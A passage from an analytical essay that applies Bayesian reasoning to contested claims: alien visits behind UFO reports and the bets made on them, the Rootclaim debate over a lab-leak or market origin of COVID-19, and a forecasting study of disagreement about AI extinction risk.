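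Multiplying the four gives 1 in 10,000. Since 10% was meant as a minimum, he has more recently put the prior between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. He compares this favourably with the prior in a murder trial. He regards the dozen best UFO cases as solid by the usual standards for testimony, and much better than the best sightings of ball lightning, a phenomenon most scientists accept. In 2021 he judged hoaxes and aliens the two most likely explanations for the hardest cases.

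Breaking a claim into steps helps critics see where they disagree, but the resulting probability depends on the number of steps. Someone who gives 10% to each hard-to-judge step will start at 1 in 100 if the story is told in two steps, 1 in 10,000 if the same story is told in four, and 1 in 100 million if it is told in eight. Hanson's chain also covers only one way for aliens to get here, and any others would add to the total probability. The writer Magnus Vinding, for instance, thinks visitors from another galaxy are more likely than visitors from a sister star.

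The fourth step has attracted the most criticism. Hanson answers that we often fail to explain what human societies do, so we should not be confident about what aliens would do. But this ignorance is a reason to give a lower number. If aliens could have thousands of aims, and only a few would lead them to be seen occasionally but never clearly, an estimate of 10% is generous.

Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, also defends a fairly high prior. He argues that complex life is probably common in our galaxy, that advanced aliens would have good reasons to watch us secretly, and that their presence would contradict no well-tested science. He concludes that evidence of their presence need not be extraordinary. That conclusion goes too far. Lane has removed one reason for an extremely low prior, but the prior could still be low because the claim requires several uncertain things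 to be true together.

### One in a billion

In *UFOs* (2021), the researcher Anders Sandberg starts from a much lower probability of alien visits, about one in a billion. He thinks intelligent life is extremely rare, and that if any existed elsewhere, it would probably have spread so widely that we could not miss it.

A probability of one in a billion is 100,000 times lower than Hanson's minimum, but the disagreement about any one step could be much smaller, because differences in the same direction multiply. If each of Hanson's four steps had a probability of about 0.6% instead of 10%, the product would be about one in a billion.

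Sandberg acknowledges that his arguments could be wrong, which is a reason for him to raise his prior. If he gave even a 1% chance that Hanson's minimum of 1 in 10,000 was right, his overall prior would be about one in a million. To stay at one in a billion, he would have to be more than 99.999% sure that Hanson's figure was too high, and few people can be that sure of an argument about how alien civilisations behave.

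The table shows how much the prior matters. The last column gives the likelihood ratio someone would need to become 95% sure of alien visitors.

| Prior probability | After a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 1,000 | Ratio needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (Hanson's upper figure) | 1 in 500 | 50% | 19,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (Hanson's lower figure) | 1 in 5,000 | 9% | 190,000 |
| 1 in a billion (Sandberg) | 1 in 500 million | 1 in a million | 19 billion |

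The last column also gives each person's sliding bar, so with a ratio of 1,000 none of them could accept the claim under either rule. But at even odds, the possibility of alien craft would justify a large research programme, whereas at one in a million, research on it would compete for funding with work on many other unlikely ideas.

Sandberg thinks the real ratio is at most about 2, because blurry lights fit fairies or visitors from a fifth dimension as well as they fit aliens. For contrast, he imagines every television channel showing a green blob that demands to meet the head of the United Nations. He gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that an elaborate prank or his own psychosis would produce such a broadcast, so the ratio is 1,000. (He says this would raise his estimate to two in a million, but his numbers give one in a million.)

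If his friends saw the broadcast too, he would raise his probability of aliens to perhaps 1 in 10. But that would rule out only psychosis, since his friends would also see the blob if it were a prank. If a prank accounted for half of that 1 in 1,000, the probability of aliens would still be only about two in a million. To reach 1 in 10, he would have to be convinced that the chance of such a prank was below about one in 100 million, though he does say he would check for one.

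### Would visitors let themselves be seen?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks real alien visitors would not look like UFOs. Anyone able to cross interstellar space could watch us with robots the size of bacteria, so they would not need large craft. He also expects them to be far more intelligent than humans. If they wanted to hide, they would succeed, and if they wanted to help, people would not be dying of cancer. If they wanted neither, they would already have taken apart the Solar System for its matter and energy.

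Vinding replies that these options leave out many mixed motives. Aliens might generally hide but show themselves now and then to test our reactions, to get us used to them gradually, as biologists sometimes do with wild apes, or to prevent a nuclear war. He also doubts anyone can be sure that tiny machines would be best for every task. He argues that Yudkowsky is wrong to say we can more or less ignore the possibility that aliens explain UFOs, but he doesn't claim they are the most likely explanation.

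Vinding also argues that we should take our own existence into account. Aliens who consume every planet they reach cannot have come here, so any visitors must be more restrained. This is correct, but it helps his case less than it seems to. Suppose there is a 10% chance that aliens have reached the Solar System, made up of 9.9% for those who would consume it, 0.09% for those who hide perfectly and 0.01% for those who are sometimes seen. Ruling out the first group raises the share of visitors who are sometimes seen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. But the probability that such visitors are here rises only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 9,000, because our existence is just as compatible with no visitors.

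His better argument is that perfectly hidden aliens may be fairly likely, with a prior of perhaps 1 to 10% or more, and that occasionally visible aliens are not very different. If the prior for hidden aliens is 1% and visible ones are a hundred times less likely, the prior for visible ones is Hanson's 1 in 10,000. Yudkowsky would dispute both the 1% and the factor of a hundred, and no observation so far can settle either.

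### Strange sightings can count against aliens

Sightings that are very hard to explain as mistakes or equipment faults are often said to be evidence of aliens, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how well aliens explain them. For example, ordinary causes might have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a record as strange as the one we have. If alien visitors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it, because they would usually either hide completely or make themselves obvious, the ratio would be 1/10. A prior of 1 in 1,000 would then fall to about 1 in 10,000, even though nobody had found a good ordinary explanation.

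Hanson already allows for this behaviour in his fourth step, so anyone who uses his prior should not count it against aliens again, but someone who starts with the probability that aliens are visiting Earth in any form still has to count it. The economist Scott Sumner separated the two claims in a 2021 comment on the economics website Econlib, giving a 1 in 100 chance that intelligent life is visiting Earth but only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the UFOs people see are its spacecraft.

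The best cases are also highly selected, since a dozen out of 100,000 reports is about one in 8,000. Even without aliens, we should expect about a dozen reports to involve coincidences that affect only one report in 8,000, such as a radar fault at the same moment as an honest misperception. Someone who treated one of these cases as a random report might think it favoured aliens by thousands to one. But 100,000 reports would be far too few to explain a well-documented case that required a one-in-a-billion coincidence.

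People also tend to stop discussing cases once they are solved. In the Navy's "Go Fast" video of 2015, an object seems to skim the sea at great speed. Analysts later used the angles and distance on the pilot's display to show that it was high above the water and moving at about the speed of the wind. As with Hanson's list of possible signs of life, a list of impressive videos is hard to weigh without also counting the false alarms.

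Missing evidence also counts. Billions of people now carry cameras, yet nobody has published a clear close-up video of an alien craft that others could verify. If there was a 90% chance that visible alien craft would have been filmed this way by now, the absence of such a video is ten times as likely if there are no such craft, which would reduce a ratio of 1,000 in their favor to 100. A defender can fairly reply that phones take poor pictures of distant objects, even ordinary drones. This suggests that 90% is too high, but it does not explain why the craft always stay distant.

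### Thorstad's objection

In *Epistemics*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) uses Hanson as an example of how not to argue for a surprising claim. He quotes an earlier essay in which Hanson estimated that at least a thousand UFO reports were both hard to explain and dramatic. Hanson wrote that error could explain only a modest fraction of them, and that readers who had looked at the cases and could not see this should perhaps "pay more attention". Thorstad points out that this is not an argument. Error is the usual explanation for reports of ghosts and Bigfoot, so Hanson needed to show why it fails for UFOs. Thorstad invokes Sagan's maxim and concludes that we should not give serious credence to secret human technology or aliens as explanations.

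Thorstad is right about the gap in Hanson's argument. One of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio is the probability that error would produce the best reports, and Hanson mostly asserts that it is low. But in his essay Thorstad does not mention Hanson's estimate of the prior or specify what probability would count as "serious credence". A reader who accepted all of his criticism of the evidence could still give the alien explanation a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is too low for belief but high enough to justify putting better cameras on aircraft.

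### Putting money on it

Some of these people have backed their opinions with money. In June 2023 an anonymous member of an online forum that Yudkowsky helped to found thought other members were too sure that UFOs had mundane explanations. He offered to pay them immediately, and in return they would pay him much more if, within five years, the forum came to think that some UFOs probably had an extraordinary explanation. Aliens would count, as would time travellers or the remnants of a lost civilisation.

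Yudkowsky offered to bet $150,000 against $1,000, covering only UFOs seen before 19 July 2023. He said he did not want to stake more than that, and returned a payment apparently meant for a larger bet. At one point the challenger reported paying $4,864 to nine people. The bets run for five years, until mid-2028, so they are still open.

Hanson's bet is with his friend and fellow economist Bryan Caplan, who published the terms on Econlib. Hanson paid Caplan $10 in advance. If Caplan becomes convinced that aliens have visited Earth during their lifetimes, he must pay Hanson $10,000, plus 5% for each year after 2021, which comes to about $12,800 in 2026. The bet ends if either of them dies first. Caplan would prefer to see the aliens himself but would accept technology too advanced for humans to have made, or long, high-quality video confirmed by several respected news organisations. The government's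 releases fall far short of that standard.

Betting odds put a rough limit on how likely someone thinks an outcome is. Yudkowsky should expect to profit if his chance of losing is below 1 in 150, so his offer suggests he thinks it is lower than that, but doesn't show how much lower. The challenger only has to think the chance is above 1 in 150, so both of them can consider an extraordinary explanation very unlikely.

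The bets are also about what people will come to believe, not whether aliens are here. Someone who now sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that aliens are here should see at most a 1 in 500 chance of ever becoming at least 50% sure of it, because a higher chance would require a higher probability today. At 1 in 500, a person in Yudkowsky's position would receive $1,000 and pay out $300 on average. Someone who still held Hanson's upper prior after studying the reports could therefore have taken Yudkowsky's side of the bet, at least if the forum's opinion followed their own.

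People also refuse bets for reasons unrelated to whether they think UFOs are alien craft. A stranger may not pay, the wording may contain a loophole, and money might be worth little after aliens arrived. One forum member dreaded having to tell his wife he had lost $20,000 while aliens might be attacking the Earth. Trust mattered a great deal in Hanson's bet because Caplan alone decides whether he is convinced.

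Bets cannot reveal whether someone puts the probability of aliens turning up at one in a million or one in a billion. A person who believed the lower figure should be happy to accept $1 now in return for a promise to pay $100 million if aliens turned up. But hardly anyone has $100 million, so almost anybody could make that promise without believing the lower figure.

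## The origin of COVID-19

The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. Many of the early patients had links to the Huanan Seafood Market, which also sold live wild animals, so the virus may have passed from an animal to people there. The main rival explanation is that it escaped by accident from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a laboratory in the city that collects and studies bat coronaviruses. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market, or a published record of the virus at the laboratory before the pandemic. The remaining evidence is indirect, and two men who disagreed about how to weigh it each bet $100,000 on the answer.

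### How Rootclaim weighs evidence

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim to apply Bayes' theorem to public controversies. Rootclaim's *Inside the Calculation* explains that analysts first list the rival hypotheses and give each a starting probability based on past cases. For each piece of evidence, they then estimate how probable it would be under each hypothesis and how likely its source would be to report it if it were false.

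Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020) started with a 78% probability that the virus had passed naturally from animals to the public and a 0.7% probability that an engineered virus had escaped from a laboratory, or odds of about 1 to 110 for an escape against a natural origin. The outbreak's location multiplied the odds of an escape by 20, and two features of the virus's genome multiplied them by 8 each. Rootclaim considered the cluster of cases at the market together with the lack of an obvious natural source near Wuhan, and the two only halved the odds. With some smaller factors, the total likelihood ratio was about 3,200, and the probability of an escape rose to 89%.

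Some of Rootclaim's inputs were odd. It gave a deliberately released bioweapon a starting probability of 16%, while noting that there was no known case of a deliberate virus release in modern history. This hardly affected the comparison between an accident and a natural origin, but it shows that a transparent calculation can contain a number few people would defend.

### The $100,000 debate

Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions against anyone who would debate them. Peter Miller, a physics student and programmer who researched the virus in his spare time, accepted, although the stake was a large part of his savings. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who held the money, describes the contest in *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024).

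The two sides agreed on two judges and paid each of them $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. Will van Treuren is a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician who has worked on viruses. The two sides debated in three video sessions, with long opening arguments followed by hours of questions. Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur, replaced Wilf for the session on genetics. Each judge could choose a winner or declare a draw, and both chose Miller.

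Miller argued that the first five confirmed cases came from the market, as did about half of the next 40. Positive samples were most common in the corner that sold wildlife, including raccoon dogs, which can carry coronaviruses. Cases doubled about every three and a half days, so if the virus had begun spreading four weeks earlier, there should have been 256 times as many cases. Wilf replied that the virus could have spread more slowly at first. An infected person could then have brought it to the crowded, badly ventilated market, and doctors who noticed the outbreak there could have looked for more patients with links to the market.

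Deigin's main evidence was the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the virus's spike protein that a human enzyme can cut, which helps the virus infect the airways. None of the virus's known close relatives has one. In 2018 the Wuhan institute had joined an American-led grant application, DEFUSE, that proposed adding such sites to coronaviruses. Miller answered that the application had failed and that the engineering was to be done at a laboratory in North Carolina. He added that the Wuhan institute had no known virus close enough to serve as a starting point, and that virologists would have expected this form of the site to work poorly.

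The sides also disagreed about two early lineages of the virus, A and B, which differ by two mutations. Lineage A is closer to the known bat viruses, but all the known market patients had lineage B. Deigin took this as a sign that the virus had spread elsewhere first. Miller thought two infected animals had passed the lineages to people separately, B a few days before A. He also pointed out that the first known cases of A were close to the market.

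### Which numbers decided the totals

Alexander later put everyone's estimates into a common format, and the table groups his entries. Numbers above 1 favor a leak, and numbers below 1 favor a natural origin. The starting odds assume that the laboratory was working on the virus, and the row on the laboratory's ability corrects for the chance that it was not.

| | Miller | Wilf | Stansifer | Van Treuren | Alexander |
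|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1/7.6 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1/4.2 |
| The outbreak began in the laboratory's city | 33 | 67 | 40 | 100 | 67 |
| Early cases at the market, positive samples near wildlife stalls | 1/130,000 | 1/2 | 1/2,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| No infected animal or sick wildlife seller found | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Two lineages | 1/2,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3.3 |
| Furin cleavage site | 1/200 | 25 | 20 | 4.3 | 25 |
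| Whether the laboratory had, or could make, the virus | 1/1 billion | 1/5 | 1/330 | 1/2,000 | 1/6 |
| Everything else | 1/40 | 1/1.5 | 1/5 | 10 | 1/2 |
| **Odds of a leak** | 1 to 5 × 10²⁰ | 530 to 1 | 1 to 1,300 | 1 to 290 | 1 to 17 |

Miller did not mean his column seriously. During the debate, Wilf gave odds of 700 million to one for a leak to illustrate what happens if nobody allows for human error. Miller responded with a slide that multiplied the probabilities of about twenty improbable steps to get odds of more than 10²⁴ to one against a leak. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander apologised for presenting these as Miller's real estimates. Even without Miller's column, the highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of almost 700,000.

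Most of that gap comes from two rows. Wilf thought the cases at the market only halved the odds of a leak, while Alexander and the judges divided them by 1,000 or 2,000. If Alexander had used Wilf's figure for the market, his total would have been about 30 to 1 in favor of a leak. Van Treuren's would have been nearly 2 to 1 in favor, and Stansifer's close to even. The judges were also far more doubtful than Wilf that the laboratory had a suitable virus and the skill to turn it into this one. Wilf, Stansifer and Alexander differed little on the furin cleavage site, which took up much of the debate.

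None of the three neutral analysts relied much on these totals. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words of reasoning and doubted that the calculation was appropriate. Van Treuren said that such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity". Alexander's first attempt contained mistakes and gave a natural origin a probability of 99.999%, but he planned to ignore that result because he believed the probability was about 90%. Legibility is still useful because anyone who reads the table can see that an argument about the market matters more than one about the lineages.

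### How surprising was the market?

Miller's strongest figure was that only about one in 10,000 people in Wuhan sold goods at the market. If a leaked virus could surface anywhere in the city, the first known patient had about a one in 10,000 chance of being one of those vendors.

Wilf found two mistakes in using this as the likelihood ratio. First, one has to divide it by the probability that a natural pandemic would surface at this market. Wilf put that below 3%, because the SARS virus of 2002 had mostly reached people through restaurants and other food handlers. At 3%, the ratio becomes 1 in 300. Second, outbreaks do not surface at random. While China kept COVID-19 almost entirely out, about half of its new outbreaks were at markets, by Wilf's count. If a leaked virus had even a 1% chance of surfacing at Huanan, the ratio would rise to 1 in 3.

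Alexander replied that investigators had traced most of those later outbreaks to imported frozen food or workers from abroad, and the largest, at Beijing's Xinfadi market, to a stall selling imported salmon. Such cases show that outbreaks often begin where infected goods arrive, but they are weak evidence of where a laboratory worker's infection would surface. He also found that scientists had warned about the danger of wildlife markets in 2004 and 2006, before the pandemic. Finally, he asked why, if the virus had already infected 30 people by early December, none of the others had started a visible cluster at a café or an office.

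Wilf was right that the 1 in 10,000 needed correcting. Alexander changed it to 1 in 2,500, because he thought the market accounted for only about a quarter of the opportunities for an animal virus to reach people in Wuhan. He then changed it to 1 in 500 to allow for errors he had not thought of, and used that ratio for the first cases. But Wilf's figure of 1/2 seems to understate the evidence. For it to be right, a leaked virus would have to be half as likely as a natural one to surface at this particular market, out of all the crowded places in a city of 12 million, and outbreaks from frozen fish do not show that.

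Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, also complains that judges who could not decide between the sides ended up with something like an average of his cautious figures and Miller's extreme ones. He could have argued for a one in a million chance that the furin cleavage site arose naturally, but he used 1 in 20 to allow for mistakes in his own model, as Jaynes allowed for deception in Mrs Stewart's card guesses.

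The complaint is reasonable because two ratios are not comparable if only one of them allows for error. But the right allowance differs between clues. Alexander imagines someone who lists 100 ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow and, out of humility, never puts the chance of avoiding any one of them above 99%. Multiplying those chances gives a probability of at most about 37% that the sun will rise.

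### When clues depend on each other

Suppose five clues each have a likelihood ratio of 4 when considered alone. If they are independent, their combined ratio is

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024

Now suppose that they partly share a cause, so that once we know the first clue, each of the others adds a ratio of only 1.3. Then the total is

4 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 11

For a claim that starts at odds of 1 to 100, the first calculation gives odds of 10 to 1 in favor, and the second gives 1 to 9. Adding weights of evidence still works in the second case if each clue is given the weight it has for someone who already knows the earlier ones. People who simply add the weights usually use each clue's larger weight on its own.

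Rootclaim tries to avoid this by grouping related clues and assessing each group in light of the earlier ones. In its example, a witness sees a suspect at a place where the police later find a weapon with the suspect's fingerprints on it. An analyst should ask how likely the fingerprints are if the suspect was there but is innocent, since the sighting has already counted against him. This is the right approach, but someone still has to estimate how much the second clue adds, usually without data.

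The furin cleavage site shows how much can depend on that estimate. Suppose there was a 1 in 10 chance that engineers would choose its unusual core sequence, and a 1 in 20 chance that they would add the extra amino acid proline in front. Multiplying gives 1 in 200 if the two choices are independent, but scientists who make one odd choice are more likely to make another, especially if they have a reason. Deigin suggested that they might have wanted a site that looked natural, to study how pandemics begin in the wild.

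If there was a 1 in 20 chance that the virus's designers were imitating nature, and they did it well, then all of the furin cleavage site's natural-looking features together can count against a leak by at most 20 to 1, because that 1 in 20 applies only once, however many features the imitation explains. Miller's table counted the site's clumsy form alone as 2,000 to 1 against a leak.

The same problem affects the case for the market. *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning, as applied to the origins of COVID-19*, an essay that favors a natural origin, shows how easily one could exaggerate that case. If Wuhan has 1,000 busy indoor places, the chance that a leak would surface at this market is 1 in 1,000. Two lineages surfaced there, so squaring that number gives 1 in a million. According to the essay, probably no one would take this figure seriously. If lineage A mutated into B after infecting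 people at or near the market, for example, one event accounts for both clusters.

The danger remains even when each ratio is estimated conditionally. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, discusses a paper that multiplied four conditional Bayes factors of 2.3, 20, 27 and 12 to get odds of 14,900 to 1 for a leak. The paper described this as overwhelming evidence. When asked for his view, the blogger said "I don't know" and explained that the hard part was the likelihoods, more than the priors. If each factor were three times too large, the corrected product would be about 180.

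### Coincidences chosen afterwards

People often notice a strange fact first and then calculate how improbable it was. In a shuffled pack, four cards of the same rank turn up in a row about once in 425 shuffles. A player who sees this might accuse the dealer of cheating, but he would have been just as suspicious of many other patterns. As with Bem's five kinds of picture, the chance of seeing some surprising pattern is much higher than the chance of seeing this particular one.

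This objection partly applies to the argument from the furin cleavage site. One writer counted the site's absence from the virus's known close relatives as evidence of hundreds to one against a natural origin. But a virus that causes a pandemic is bound to be unusual, and this site helped it spread. The estimate should therefore use the probability that a natural pandemic virus would have some rare feature of this kind, which is much higher than the probability that a random bat virus would.

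On the other hand, Alexander points out that people suspected the laboratory before anyone noticed the furin cleavage site, so the theory wasn't invented to explain the site. The DEFUSE application also made the site something like a prediction of the theory, though a weaker one than if the institute had been known to be doing the work.

Coincidences also look stranger when people define them too narrowly. A blogger called Roko argued that Wuhan has only 0.5% of China's population, and that the pandemic began in a window of about 2 years out of the 80 when a natural one might have occurred. Multiplying these fractions gives a probability of 1 in 8,000. *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning* replied that new pandemics mostly start in cities near the relevant wildlife, and that Wuhan has closer to 2.75% of those cities' population. It added that the suspicious kind of research had been possible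 for about eight years, so a pandemic in 2012 might have looked suspicious too. These two changes raise the probability to 1 in 360.

The essay also argued that laboratories in many Chinese cities had done research that would have looked suspicious after a local outbreak. Alexander found this unconvincing because Wuhan's laboratory did much more work on coronaviruses than the others. His judgment seems right, and even in Miller's table the location favors a leak by a factor of 33.

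A well-known 2022 study by Pekar and colleagues concluded that the two lineages came from two separate infections by animals. Physicist Michael Weissman reports in *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that the study's published odds of 60 to 1 fell to 4.3 to 1 after the researchers corrected coding errors. Angus McCowan, who found those errors, also found a logical mistake: the study required a single infection to produce two lineages of roughly the observed size and difference, but let two infections produce lineages of any size and difference. Weissman likens this to comparing the chance that one suspect drives a blue Toyota with the chance that another drives a car. He says that fixing the mistake makes a single infection more likely. These corrections matter little for the totals above, since both judges gave the lineages no weight.

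Wilf noticed that very large ratios pointing in opposite directions are a warning sign of such mistakes. Suppose an analyst finds one clue that is 10,000 times as likely under a lab leak and another that is 10,000 times as likely under a natural origin. If both ratios are right, a 1 in 10,000 coincidence has happened whichever hypothesis is true. If analysts make an error that would create such a conflict even 1 time in 100, an error is about 100 times as likely as a real coincidence. Alexander agreed and reduced some of his ratios.

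### Weissman and the word "maybe"

Weissman thinks Alexander still relies far too much on the market. By his count, the market evidence, including the two lineages, multiplies Alexander's odds of a natural origin by 2,200. Without it, Alexander's other estimates would favor a leak by 130 to 1. Weissman suggests that a realistic factor might be 20, based on market outbreaks in other Asian cities, which would make the odds about 6.5 to 1 in favor of a leak.

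Weissman argues that the market evidence is strong only if several conditions hold. For example, the search for early patients must not have been biased towards the market, Chinese officials must have had good reasons for removing some early cases from their reports, and early signs of the virus in Italian sewage must have been false alarms. In his view, the factor for the market cannot be higher than the odds that all these conditions hold, and nobody could be 2,200 to 1 sure that they do.

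Weissman gives an example from his own analysis of how such conditions can fail. The furin cleavage site contains a pair of genetic "words" that is rare in related viruses. He first put the chance of this in a natural virus at about 1 in 1,500, assuming that the site was like the rest of the genome. He later realised that the site had probably arisen as a single large insertion, in which the pair is much more common, and changed his estimate to 1 in 50.

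However, Weissman's limit on the market evidence is too strict. If there is a 10% chance that some condition fails, his rule allows a factor of at most 9. But faulty data would not necessarily point to this market. If they did so one time in 20 after a leak, the probability of the market evidence after a leak would be about 1 in 200. The factor could then be as high as 200, which would still leave Alexander slightly in favor of a natural origin.

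A biased search is the most serious worry, because doctors who look for patients near the market will find them there. Weissman sees evidence of this bias in a map that Worobey and colleagues published in *Science* in 2022. Patients with no known link to the market lived closer to it, on average, than patients who had been there. If the virus had spread outwards from the market, the unlinked patients should have been later in the chain of infection and so lived further away.

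Alexander answered that vendors might have infected people at nearby restaurants, while shoppers came from all over the city. Weissman replied that this could be true, but that the original argument for the market had assumed a much simpler pattern of spread, and its defenders should not drop that assumption only when it becomes inconvenient. Alexander also has a simpler argument that does not depend on the map. The first five known cases came from the market, and according to Miller, officials did not start looking for links to it until 30 December. *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable* (Weissman, 2026) argues that the virus probably first infected people earlier and elsewhere.

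### Which origin is the null hypothesis?

The burden-of-proof rule requires a default. Most new infectious diseases come from animals, and according to Wikipedia's *COVID-19 lab leak theory*, scientists consider this one "of probable animal origin", though some dispute that. On this view, anyone who blames a laboratory is making the extraordinary claim. But someone who starts with the outbreak's proximity to a leading coronavirus laboratory may think the natural explanation needs defending. In a poll Alexander cites, 66% of Americans believed in a leak and 16% in a natural origin.

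The estimates in the table help explain why each default seems obvious to its supporters. Before counting the location, Miller and Alexander thought a natural pandemic more likely than a leak. After counting it, all five favored a leak, as long as the laboratory was working on the virus. Whether a leak is extraordinary therefore depends on which facts people treat as background and which as evidence. A Bayesian gets the same answer either way, provided they count the location only once.

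Official assessments disagree as well. Grokipedia's *COVID-19 lab leak theory* lists several intelligence agencies that favor a leak, including the FBI with moderate confidence and the US Department of Energy with low confidence. In 2025 the CIA also judged a leak more likely, with low confidence because of limited data, while Germany's foreign intelligence service put the probability at 80% to 90%. By contrast, according to the fact-checking website Lenz, the most authoritative scientific reviews consider the origin unresolved but favor the wildlife trade. Its leading source is a June 2025 assessment for the World Health Organization.

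An agency's confidence level describes the quality of its evidence, so "low confidence" does not mean that the agency thinks a leak unlikely. It also leaves unclear whether "more likely" means 55% or 80%. The German figure is easier to compare with others because it gives odds of between 4 to 1 and 9 to 1 in favor of a leak. Alexander's considered opinion was 9 to 1 against. A group of experienced forecasters, in a report published around the time of the debate, put the odds at 3 to 1 against. Two independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would be enough to move either the German service or Alexander to the other's position.

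A 95% standard of proof requires odds of 19 to 1, and none of these three estimates reaches that in either direction. Under that standard, the choice of default would decide the argument. A burden of proof also gives the favored side a reason to withhold evidence. Much of the evidence here is in China, where officials restricted research into the origin and had the market's animals killed without testing the raccoon dogs. The debate avoided this problem because neither side had the burden of proof and the judges could declare a draw.

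Governments do not need to settle the origin of COVID-19 before acting. Even a 10% chance that research caused a pandemic that killed millions is a strong reason to make laboratories safer, as a similar chance that a market caused it is to regulate the wildlife trade. Alexander and Weissman disagree about the origin, but according to Weissman, both want to end experiments with potentially dangerous new pathogens.

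### Counting clues instead of weighing them

Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in Rootclaim's method and see whether they reached similar answers on their own. Wilf doubted that this would convince a wide audience. The exercise would still be the most direct test of whether the numbers come from the evidence or from the person supplying them.

López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, propose a different remedy for political scientists who study single historical cases. They imagine a researcher with 12 clues about how an authoritarian leader came to power, nine of which, including a secret memo, favor her explanation. If she assigns a likelihood ratio of 50 to the memo and 5 to each of the other clues, in the direction each one points, her Bayes factor is 156,250. A colleague who assigns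 2 to the memo and 1.5 to each of the others gets about 15. They agree on which side each clue favors but disagree about how strongly.

López and colleagues therefore use only the count. They imagine a pool of all the clues the researcher could have found. If her explanation is right, more than half of the pool favors it, and if the rival is right, at most half does. They calculate two Bayes factors. The first treats every share that each explanation allows as equally likely. The second is a worst case, which sets the share under the rival at exactly one half, the value most favorable to the rival.

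Let N be the number of clues and k the number that favor the researcher's explanation. Write C(n, j) for the number of ways to choose j things from n, and let S be the sum of C(N + 1, j) for every j from 0 to k. Then

equal-weights Bayes factor = S / (2^(N+1) − S)

worst-case Bayes factor = S / ((N + 1) × C(N, k))

For nine clues out of 12, S is 7,814, so the two factors are 7,814/378, or about 20.7, and 7,814/2,860, or about 2.7. López and colleagues would set the rival aside only if the first factor is at least 20 and the second is above 1, so this example just passes.

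The method gives a cautious answer when applied to Alexander's estimates. Excluding the starting odds, eight entries in his full table favor a natural origin and six favor a leak. The equal-weights factor is 2.3 in favor of a natural origin and the worst-case factor is 0.5, so neither explanation can be dismissed. That caution seems sensible, given how much informed people disagree.

But counting gives the cluster at the market the same weight as a doubt about whether the institute would have found this virus interesting. López and colleagues let the researcher count an especially strong clue several times. If the first cases at the market count as ten ordinary clues, the two factors rise to 87 and 6.8, and a natural origin passes both tests. If the outbreak's location in Wuhan also counts as ten, they fall back to 1.7 and 0.3. The verdict still depends on the disputed question of how much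 the market matters, but everyone can now see that it does.

The count also depends on how finely someone divides the evidence, since one fact about the market could become three entries. An explanation can be true even if most of the available clues point the other way, for instance after a successful cover-up. Dependence between clues is still a problem too. In the 12-clue example, a correlation of just 0.02 between every pair reduces the first factor from 20.7 to 13.8, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it to 2.2.

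The proposal's test for a biased search may be its most useful part. López and colleagues calculate how much easier clues for one side would have to be to find before the conclusion changed. In their example, the first factor falls to 20 if the search is only 1% more likely to find a clue for the researcher's explanation than one for its rival. Doctors in Wuhan who were looking for patients with links to the market could easily have introduced a larger bias.

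## Forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity is about the future, and there is no past case to compare it with, so the choice of default outcome matters even more than it does in the debate over the origin of COVID-19. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, paid people who disagreed sharply about this danger to debate it for two months. Both sides accepted Sagan's maxim, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

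### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find out why AI specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, disagreed about human extinction. In a tournament the year before the study, the specialists had given extinction a much higher probability than the superforecasters did. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were seriously concerned, mostly AI safety researchers.

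The participants read background material, debated in an online forum and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning that humanity would die out or collapse for at least a million years.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. Each side could summarise the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says he sees no evidence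 that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement.

A probability of 0.12% means odds of 1 to 832, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 208 (832 divided by 4) would therefore move the median sceptic to the median concerned participant's position. That is only a little more evidence than two positive results from the laboratory in the first example, each with a likelihood ratio of 10.

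The figure of 208 depends on using medians. The mean estimates were 0.46% for the sceptics and 23.8% for the concerned group, a factor of 68 apart in odds. The sceptics' final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of about 20,000, which is far wider than the gap between the two medians. The most worried sceptic was close to the least worried member of the concerned group, who said 2.4%. Karger warns that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very improbable events. This matters most for the sceptics, because 0.01% and 0.1% feel similar but differ tenfold in odds.

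### Two defaults

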